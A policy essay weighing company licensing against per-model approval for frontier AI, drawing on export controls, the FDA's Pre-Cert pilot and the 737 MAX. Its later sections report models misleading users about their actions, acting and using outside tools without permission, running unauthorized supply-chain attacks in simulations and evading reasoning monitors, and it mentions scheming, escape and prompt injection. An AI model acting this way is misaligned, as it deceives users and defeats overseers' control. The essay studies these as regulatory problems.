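Long-term understaffing may be part of it. GAO found that BIS processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013. The division that handles licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

Waits also vary a lot around the average. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the association that licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported waits far longer than the official figures, though semiconductor exports made up an unusually large part of the sample.

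A government can shorten the queue for licences by requiring fewer applications. In 2024 the US eased its defence-related licensing requirements for Australia and the UK. Applications for those two countries were about 50% lower in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to a Commerce official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025).

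British exporters applied for 14,849 standard individual licences and 444 open individual licences in 2025, and registered 1,192 times to use open general ones. The government made 10,921 decisions on standard licences, 95% of them to issue the licence, according to the UK Government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. In another 2,865 cases officials told the applicant that the goods didn't need a licence, which suggests that many exporters struggle to tell whether the rules apply to them, even with a published list.

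The UK aims to finish 70% of standard applications within 20 working days. On its new computer system it managed 53% in 2025 and 66% in the first quarter of 2026. It also aims to finish 99% within 60 working days, a target it has met only twice since 2013. The median time on the new system in 2025 was 19 working days. This is not directly comparable with the American average, because it leaves out time spent waiting for information from the exporter and the American figure is in calendar days.

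The published figures can't show how much British trade goes through each type of licence, because companies with open licences don't have to state values in advance. The UK Government's *Note of corrections* raises the 2025 total for licences that do carry a value from £9.7 billion to £13.9 billion.

The EU does publish a breakdown. Its latest report, from June 2026, covers 2024, when governments authorized dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion.

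| EU authorization type, 2024 | Number | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (bulk) | At most about 2,100 | €36.5 billion | 47% |
| Individual (specific) | 18,549 | €24 billion | 31% |
| EU general | 89,388 | €9 billion | 12% |
| National general | 23,406 | €1 billion | 1% |

Global authorizations made up less than 2% of all authorizations but almost half the value. That share of value is only a rough guide to actual trade, because governments often grant global authorizations with estimated or open-ended values and exporters may ship much less. The number of global authorizations is the total of 133,470 minus the other three types, and the rest of the value falls outside these four types. The counts for general authorizations are incomplete because some of the data is reported voluntarily.

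Refusals are rare in the EU too. Member states reported 487 in 2024, worth €0.2 billion. Companies are unlikely to apply for sales they know the government will block, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that officials are careless. Requiring a specific licence gives officials the chance to refuse, but how often they do so depends heavily on the policy of the government in power. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The bureau presents this as proof that its predecessors rubber-stamped applications, though it doesn't say how many companies applied in either period. The drop is still far too large to be explained by the shorter period alone.

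### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Export officials spend most of their effort on the buyer. The UK refused 508 individual licences in 2025, and in 437 of those cases it cited the risk that the goods would reach an undesirable user or be used for an undesirable purpose, though it often gives more than one reason for a refusal. By contrast, a regulator reviewing a model mainly wants to know what it can do and how it behaves.

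Export controls include a judgment about the product, but officials make most of it in advance, when they write the control list. To classify a laser, an exporter compares its specifications with the list, and the answer holds for every identical laser. But someone has to test a new AI model to find its dangerous abilities, and experts still disagree about the tests. Classification is a quick first step in export licensing, but its equivalent would be the hardest part of licensing AI.

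Export controls are a more useful guide when a developer wants to offer a powerful system to a limited group, such as vetted security firms. A regulator could look at each customer's identity, intended use and record, and it would need a way to check what it was told. BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in fiscal 2025, but only 54 of them before deciding on a licence, so it must judge most buyers from documents and intelligence. When a developer opens a model to the public or publishes its weights, the regulator has no list of recipients to examine.

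Vetting customers also does little about a model that is dangerous in itself. A sensitive laser is fairly safe in a respectable laboratory, but an AI system that deceives its developer or escapes its user's control could do harm even if every customer is honest. Since export controls apply when technology goes to foreigners, they are a poor guide to what a developer should be allowed to offer at home.

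The European Commission explains that global authorizations reduce the burden on officials and exporters when there are many similar transactions. This is a strong argument for export licensing, where BIS has 30,000 applications a year to process. It is weaker for frontier models, because there may be only a few dozen a year and a regulator with enough expert staff could review each one. It becomes stronger if developers need permission for every update or new customer.

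| Export permission | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the parallel breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification on the control list | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | An exporter can read a laser's power off a specification sheet. A regulator has to discover what a model can do, and the answer can change with an update. |
| Specific licence (UK standard individual, EU individual) | Deployment approval for one model, named customers and a stated use | Export officials mainly judge the recipient, while a model reviewer mainly judges the product. A public release has no named recipients. |
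| Bulk licence (UK open individual, EU global) | Company licence for stated kinds of model and release | An exporter's licence lists known types of item and, usually, the countries they can go to. A developer's licence might cover models with abilities that nobody has yet seen. |
| General licence (UK open general, EU general, US licence exceptions) | Published rule letting anyone release models that meet set conditions | Governments mostly use general licences for trade with friendly countries. AI has no equally simple sign that a release is safe. |
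| Validated end-user status | List of vetted customers to whom any developer may offer restricted models | A trustworthy customer is little protection against a model that misbehaves by itself. |
| No close equivalent | Model approval for release to anyone | Export officials rarely have to decide whether a product is safe for everyone in the world to have. |

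## The case for licensing the developer

The fullest argument for regulating AI at the level of the company comes from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. They made it in July 2025, and Ball took it further in late June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional written shortly after the export-control order against Anthropic's models.

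Neither text endorses a government licence. The 2025 paper defends a company trigger but leaves open what the law should then require, partly because its authors may disagree about that. Ball's essay comes closer, because he wants private auditors to certify the largest labs and suggests that governments could make certification a condition of taking part in the field. That would in effect be a company licence. But he is also open to a softer version in which certified labs get some protection from lawsuits, or the government buys only from them, and labs could still legally operate without a certificate.

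Their reasons can still be put together into a case for a licence:

1. Much of the danger lies in a company's conduct, such as weak security, poor vetting of staff and risky internal use of models, and not only in the models it releases.
2. Models change too fast to be the unit of law.
3. The companies at the frontier are few, and the list changes slowly.
4. Regulators have very little technical skill to spread around.
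5. A sound organization produces safe products.

The conclusion is that a government should examine the organization and then let it release models without asking each time.

A legislature could accept the claims about conduct, pace, numbers and skill and still insist on reviewing every model, because those claims only show that some rules should apply to companies. To let a licensed company skip the review, the legislature also has to believe that sound organizations produce safe products, and this is the claim Ball and Ramakrishnan support least. They argue that a badly run company can make any model dangerous, but that doesn't show that a well-run company's models are safe.

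### Danger in a company's conduct

A developer could discover a much better way of training models but guard it so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model. Rules about models would not address this failure, because the developer's own models did not cause it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could regulate the secret directly, because a legal description of dangerous algorithms might itself tip off foreign rivals. They also imagine a developer that quietly removes an internal safeguard against theft or sabotage.

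One failure can also undermine everything the company does afterwards. A developer might unknowingly use a model that works against the developer's intentions to train the next model or monitor the company's security. An insider who takes control of the testing process could make every later test result worthless. Ball adds that all the leading labs plan to devote a large part of their computing power to internal models that do AI research. A check at release would come after much of that work.

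Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects to a general system for supervising developers. He argues that in most of the scenarios that worry people, the problem is that somebody gains access to a particular capability. He would therefore prefer rules about access, perhaps with identity checks like the ones banks make on new customers.

This is a good objection when the danger is a customer who wants to build a weapon, but it doesn't apply to a thief, who never signs up as a customer, or to a model that the developer keeps for itself. So the claim about conduct still holds, but its consequence is modest, because California already makes large developers write rules on protecting their model weights and on internal use without requiring a licence. A licence would add the power to stop a company with bad security before anything goes wrong.

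### Models that will not hold still

For several years, governments could have followed AI progress fairly easily. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. That took scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators could track. Researchers had also found patterns, called scaling laws, that roughly predicted a model's capability from the resources used to train it.

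OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, weakened that link. The model works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time, so its abilities depend partly on how much computing power it uses for each question after training. Developers also used to devote about 99% of their training compute to pre-training, but by mid-2025 industry observers thought that later stages took 10 to 20%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

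Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case. A model above the legal threshold does most of the work of inventing a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the law would cover the new model because a covered model helped design it, and whether the answer would change if human researchers contributed a great deal or the new model went on to invent another design. Each state could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in the next. Ball expects that models may eventually change hourly and differ between users.

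The two authors compare how US law regulates drugs and banks. It regulates drugs mostly one at a time, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop, and a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something the company does later. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law regulates banks largely as institutions, with requirements that vary by size. The authors think frontier AI is more like banking, and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." Users try to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, websites contain hidden instructions meant to hijack it, and attackers may plant triggers in its training data.

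The comparison works well for hosted models, which the developer can keep defending, but poorly for downloadable ones. Once a company publishes a model's weights, its later good conduct does little to protect anyone, so an official review is useful only before publication, as with a drug.

Under a company-level law, someone still has to decide which changes matter. Besides regular reports, Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a developer disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, which requires deciding what "substantial" means. But a wrong answer would only make one report late, whereas under a model trigger it could take the model out of the law altogether.

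*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from similar facts. It would allow only developers that submit to oversight to train potentially risky models. It favours a compute trigger because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If the runs are that rare, an agency could examine every one. Ball says that labs produce many models, and often. Both could be right, since a developer can make many releases from one large training run, but the number of reviews an agency faces depends heavily on whether it counts runs or releases.

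Ball also prefers standing permission to repeated approval because developers learn how to make safeguards work by watching the public use them. Anthropic released its Fable model with very strict limits on what it would do, and he thinks the company could have improved those limits quickly with data from real use. It lost that data when the public lost access. His point is fair for hosted models, which a developer can correct after release, but it assumes that the early mistakes will be small.

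### How few, and how stable

Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten in the US in 2025, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models.

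The stability of a spending threshold is more doubtful. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies and their budgets change far more slowly than their models do, so a legislature would seldom have to revise the threshold. That is probably true of the very top companies. But Ball also argues against thresholds based on models because a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in six, twelve and eighteen months. He applies this even to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose abilities had alarmed officials. If he is right, the same trend weakens a company threshold, because a company spending far less than $1 billion could soon build a model with the same abilities and never need a licence.

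Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They answer that rules for the leading companies would still be necessary, even if they weren't enough, because those companies would pose risks of their own, such as unusually capable models that scheme against their developers during training. A legislature could write a second set of company rules for a few followers, but if there were many, it might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such restrictions would harm personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, but they would at least spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

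Some of the followers are abroad. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Chinese labs are now the global default for models with downloadable weights. An American licence gives officials no control over a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Strict rules at home may also push customers towards such models. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that the administration's limits on access to advanced US models were speeding up business interest in open-source alternatives. Those limits applied to particular models, so the evidence counts at least as much against model approval as against company licences.

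A large company would struggle to escape the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries, since the law can already treat connected firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also allow a trigger that covers any company exceeding either of two limits, one on research spending and one on spending on computing power.

A small company can legally avoid needing a license by not growing past the threshold. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that start-ups would stay below any size that brings compliance costs. If the threshold is $1 billion in spending a year, this concern applies only to the handful of companies already spending hundreds of millions. It becomes more serious if lawmakers lower the threshold to cover companies behind the leaders.

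### Scarce expertise

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even with unlimited money, government would be short of people who understand frontier AI, and that it should spend their time on the few companies that matter most. In his essay, Ball writes that the administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, and that senior officials fired that person within days. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies. Government salaries and slow purchasing make it hard to attract better-equipped teams.

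The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, agrees that capacity is the constraint. It warns that a proposed framework's pre-release review would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. But it also suggests that with about five labs, the government could assess them itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A small industry makes both companies easier to supervise and models easier to review.

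The argument also assumes that judging a company takes less expertise than judging a model, which seems doubtful. An examiner who can't tell whether a model is dangerous will have trouble telling whether the company's tests for danger are any good. Ball would have private auditors, licensed by the government, supply the expertise, but Stout points out that the companies they assess would pay them, as banks and other issuers paid the credit-rating agencies.

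The auditors would begin by checking each lab against its own safety framework, so at first a lab would earn its certificate as a "sound organization" by keeping commitments it wrote itself. Ball acknowledges this weakness and replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading labs are in the best position to try, and that there isn't much time. He thinks that over a few years, auditors working inside several labs could learn enough to settle on common practices.

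### Does a licence protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing have said from the start that it would favour the companies already in the lead. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls the idea "impractical and anti-competitive", but it still favours binding standards and a dedicated regulator. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how lawmakers who lack expertise turn for advice to the firms they mean to regulate, and those firms end up writing the rules. Senator Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing regime in 2023, told Axios (2023) that getting companies with fewer resources through it was a challenge. He said there was a way to do it but didn't describe one.

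The industry's behaviour partly supports the critics. Ball notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all expressed some support for the broad idea of independent verification, and he discloses that he is about to join OpenAI. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does mean that the proposal's natural supporters include the three companies with the most to gain from a badly designed version.

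Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high spending threshold leaves start-ups alone, which reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. This addresses the cost of compliance but not the commercial value of having the government's trust. Ball argues that certification could work without being mandatory, because he predicts that few large corporations would buy from a lab without a certificate and that such a lab would struggle to find insurance. But a start-up too small for the law to cover would also have no certificate to show those customers, unless it could volunteer for one.

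An established company with a licence could release its next model at once, while a start-up that had just grown past the threshold would have to wait for its first appraisal. Ball explains that a lab earns back a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. The start-up would lose some of those months, and its investors would know this in advance. A legislature could reduce the delay by setting a deadline for deciding first applications and letting smaller companies apply early.

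Nobody can yet measure how large these effects would be for AI. Model-by-model review also favours richer companies, since the cost of each review weighs more on a company with less money. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' worry that even a voluntary slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were catching up. A company licence differs in that the advantage lasts from one model to the next.

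### The FDA's attempt to certify software makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to test whether a sound organization can be trusted to produce safe products. It regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease under a 1976 medical device law designed for products that change slowly, but companies update such software constantly. In July 2017 the agency launched a pilot programme called Pre-Cert to see whether it could approve this software based largely on its confidence in the manufacturer.

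The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), assumes that consistently and rigorously using good processes to develop, monitor and maintain software results in safe and effective software. A supporter of licensing AI companies would start from almost the same premise.

The plan had four steps, which FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out:

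1. The FDA would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of the company.
2. It would decide whether a given product needed any review before sale.
3. If the product did, the review would be a shortened one.
4. The company would monitor how the product performed in real use.

The appraisals looked at twelve elements, including leadership, risk management, testing and the handling of outside suppliers.

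The FDA chose nine of 103 applicants, according to the trade publication RAPS: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It deliberately mixed start-ups with large companies. It stopped at nine because an agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it can ask ten or more parties the same questions.

FDA staff tested the idea in two ways. First, they went back to products they had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of a company appraisal could have replaced some of the usual paperwork. A bare statement that the company was certified could have, and so could a full report that reviewers could study, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. Second, they took new products from volunteers and compared the ordinary review with a "mock" package that combined a company appraisal with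 a shortened review. These products all still went through the ordinary process, so the pilot never let a company sell a product on the basis of its appraisal alone.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly because it concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law. It could run the pilot only through the route for new types of device that have no equivalent on the market, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any conditions it attached to such a device would also have applied to equivalent devices from other manufacturers, so it could not set conditions for trusted companies alone. Nor could it demand more information than the law already required. The participants volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

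Some of the trouble was practical. The FDA collected 250 performance measures, such as defects, complaints and how often a company had to withdraw an update. It began the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions.

The FDA's most important finding for AI was that company appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. Even for low-risk devices, the agency said it needed further work before it could tell which ones an appraisal alone would cover. But it thought a good appraisal could shorten later reviews, because facts about how a company writes and tests software apply to all its products and don't need checking every time.

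The FDA's finding does not disprove the premise, because the agency never measured whether companies with better appraisals made safer software, and Congress could remove the legal obstacles. But frontier models are among the most novel kinds of software, and an appraisal of the company would not show whether a particular model can help someone break into a power grid. If the FDA's finding carries over, a company licence could shorten model reviews, but they would still be necessary.

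### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than the FDA by letting approved companies carry out certification tasks on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing's unit consists of Boeing employees, who are supposed to act independently and represent the FAA. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, a production certificate approves the system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate.

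The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design from 1967. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and took readings from only one of two sensors. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another in Ethiopia less than five months later. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published a 2020 report blaming faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had become too close to the company. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) summarizes the findings that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had sometimes failed to alert the agency to potential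 safety problems, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The investigators also traced the failures to pressure on Boeing to keep up with Airbus, which led to extensive cost-cutting. Competition damaged Boeing's judgement despite its decades of experience building airliners, and AI labs are in a race at least as intense.

The crashes are also evidence against relying on product approval. The MAX had a type certificate, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that its certification had complied with the rules. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the report found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in an existing model, and that the agency didn't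 fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA treated a changed product as a familiar one, which is close to the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan see in AI models.

The same audit found that the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, but the inspector general still doubted that the agency could spot future high-risk problems in the unit through its oversight. The FAA accepted all 14 of his office's recommendations.

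The FAA took back only parts of Boeing's authority. According to the FAA (2026), it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that the FAA responded by capping 737 MAX production. By then, FAA staff had been issuing the final certificates for new MAX jets for more than four years. Taking the final check away from Boeing had not fixed sloppy work earlier in the factory, which is a point in favour of supervising a company's conduct.

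Restoring trust was awkward too. A later inspector general's report urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before getting its authority back. A Senate Commerce Committee document shows that the FAA agreed to do this by September 30, 2025, and that reports of undue pressure on the delegated staff had continued. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years in May 2025 and returned part of the certificate work on September 29, the day before the deadline.

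The FAA was more careful in returning the authority. Under the arrangement the FAA (2025) announced, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA reported that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. On July 20, 2026, it restored Boeing's authority for all new aircraft of both types. The FAA still inspects and audits the production system and monitors Boeing's safety culture. The restored authority covers only finished aircraft and, as the aviation magazine Airways explains, doesn't let Boeing certify the designs of the MAX or the 787.

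The alternating weeks are the closest either case comes to a direct test of whether a regulator can trust a company to check its own products. Boeing passed, but it knew the FAA was watching, and both sides were comparing finished aircraft with a design the FAA had already approved. CAISI and a leading lab could try something similar by assessing the same models separately for a year and comparing the results. They would first have to agree on what a model must do to pass.

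## The case for approving each model

Supporters of model approval want a regulator to examine every frontier model before release, however well run its developer is. They argue that a model's danger depends on what it can do, which can change sharply between two models from the same company, and that tests before release can detect the change. They add that some releases cannot be undone, so finding a problem afterwards may be too late. They also argue that a regulator can decide quickly enough for the review to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

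### Two models from one company

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's most advanced publicly available model was GPT-5.6 Sol, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Two days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has since compared both models and the later GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

The AI Security Institute used to plant a weak path in its practice networks for a model to find, but Zero Energy has none. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, with no human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra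 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions might not do as well. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that the models could break into any real company. But the safeguards were off for GPT-5.6 Sol too, so safeguards don't explain why it failed.

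Going from no successes to all successes probably makes the change look more sudden than it was, because steady improvement at each step of an attack can produce a jump in how often the whole attack succeeds. If a break-in takes twenty steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about once in a hundred attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about four times in five. A regulator still has to care about the jump, because the finished attack does the damage.

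Finer-grained tests show smaller jumps. The security firm Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, ran both models on several sets of hacking tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains at every level except the hardest, where neither model solved anything. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in spring 2026 on The Last Ones, an easier network built by the AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

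| Test | Older model | Newer model from the same company |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, break-ins | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks solved | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
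| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 | Claude Mythos Preview: 22 |

The developer may not even have intended the jump. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously. If so, an official who inspects a company's staff, plans and rules could easily miss such a jump.

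In practice, a regulator would have to judge a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards. A regulator that judged only ability would have had to refuse it, and would presumably have to refuse most of its successors too.

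OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a different problem. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar." According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behaviour, so that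 behaviour may well have come with the added persistence.

Within about three months, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, rejected GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. An official who had appraised the company in August could not have predicted that sequence. OpenAI doesn't rely on its own general competence either. It runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra even from internal use, which amounts to a private form of model approval.

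But no law made OpenAI drop the model. A supporter of company licences can fairly say that a good organization caught its own bad product, and that a licence need only require every developer to run such checks. A supporter of model approval has to reply that another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial quarter, would release the model anyway. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It could be rare because few models are that bad or because few companies would stop, and we can't tell which from one case.

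### What the tests catch and what they miss

OpenAI also found early signs of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. On August 7, almost four weeks before the release, it said it could not rule out the Critical level after its early tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The British results in December supported its eventual rating. So developers can find at least some dangerous abilities before release if they look for them.

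The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The total probably also includes tests of released models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that its staff can measure what the model itself can do. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have now joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving the agency early access, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

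This is a respectable record of testing, but it is little evidence of how CAISI would perform as a gatekeeper. The agreements are voluntary and serve to share information and encourage improvements. CAISI has no pass mark and focuses on national security. A model that misleads users about its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, might do nothing alarming on a test about weapons or hacking.

Test results also depend on which situations the testers think of. On September 28, more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations without permission, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and pushed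 malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Yet OpenAI's own evaluations indicated that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both can be true because the testers put the model in different situations, but a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's results would have had a more favorable view of the model.

The same eWeek article reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors for misbehaviour when conditions push it to. A review that relies on reading the model's reasoning becomes less reliable as models get better at this.

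Test designers also struggle to keep up. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the Zero Energy test network to hold out much longer, but the Astra models beat it the first time they tried. A network that every new model can break into can't be used to rank them, so a regulator that wrote this test into its approval rules would have to replace it almost immediately.

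Testing carries some danger of its own. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. In one case, the UK institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could find their own tools. In another, at Irregular, the test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Mandatory testing would mean more runs of this kind, on more models. The testers would need very good security, and the UK institute said in October that its own security still needed work.

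### Releases that nobody can take back

The strongest part of the argument for model approval is that nobody can recall published weights. A regulator could let companies launch first and examine the model afterwards if it could always reverse a bad release easily, but it can't reverse the release of a downloadable model.

The case is harder to make for hosted models, because the developer can withdraw one within hours. But withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. A criminal who used it for a week to find flaws in hospital software would still know where the flaws are. This matters more the better the model is at such tasks and the longer the developer would take to notice the misuse, so the case for reviewing hosted models grows with each jump in ability.

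A staged release reduces the risk without refusing approval outright. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations and kept its strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Mike Sexton, an adviser at the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes making this the general approach in *Check Before Launch* (2026). He wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first, and every decision to block or release a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Strictly speaking, that would turn model approval into a series of deployment approvals.

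Foreign developers can undo some of the benefit. In 2025, models with downloadable weights trailed the leaders on hacking tasks by 6 to 10 months, and the AI Security Institute has found a narrower gap since. It warns that its results predate the leaders' latest jumps, which open models may not match as quickly. But if the gap is a matter of months, refusing to approve a model in the United States only delays the spread of its abilities. How useful that delay is depends on whether anyone uses the time, for instance to repair the software that such a model would attack.

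Approval at release also comes too late if a thief takes the weights first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a "release gate", at which officials could demand more tests, more safeguards or more training before authorizing a risky model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also suggests requiring approval for the training run itself, as regulators already do for some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. That would address the risk of theft, but officials would have to decide before they had a model to test.

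### Deciding in time

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too little for reliable and systematic assessments. He proposes at least $100 million a year, as do the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act. He also calls the agency understaffed but gives no headcount. If CAISI reviewed thirty frontier models a year and did nothing else, its present budget would allow $500,000 for each, while $100 million would allow more than $3 million.

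Very little of that money would go on running the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in on Zero Energy cost $168, so a dozen runs might cost around $2,000. Most of the money would pay for the months of expert work needed to build a test hard enough to be worth running.

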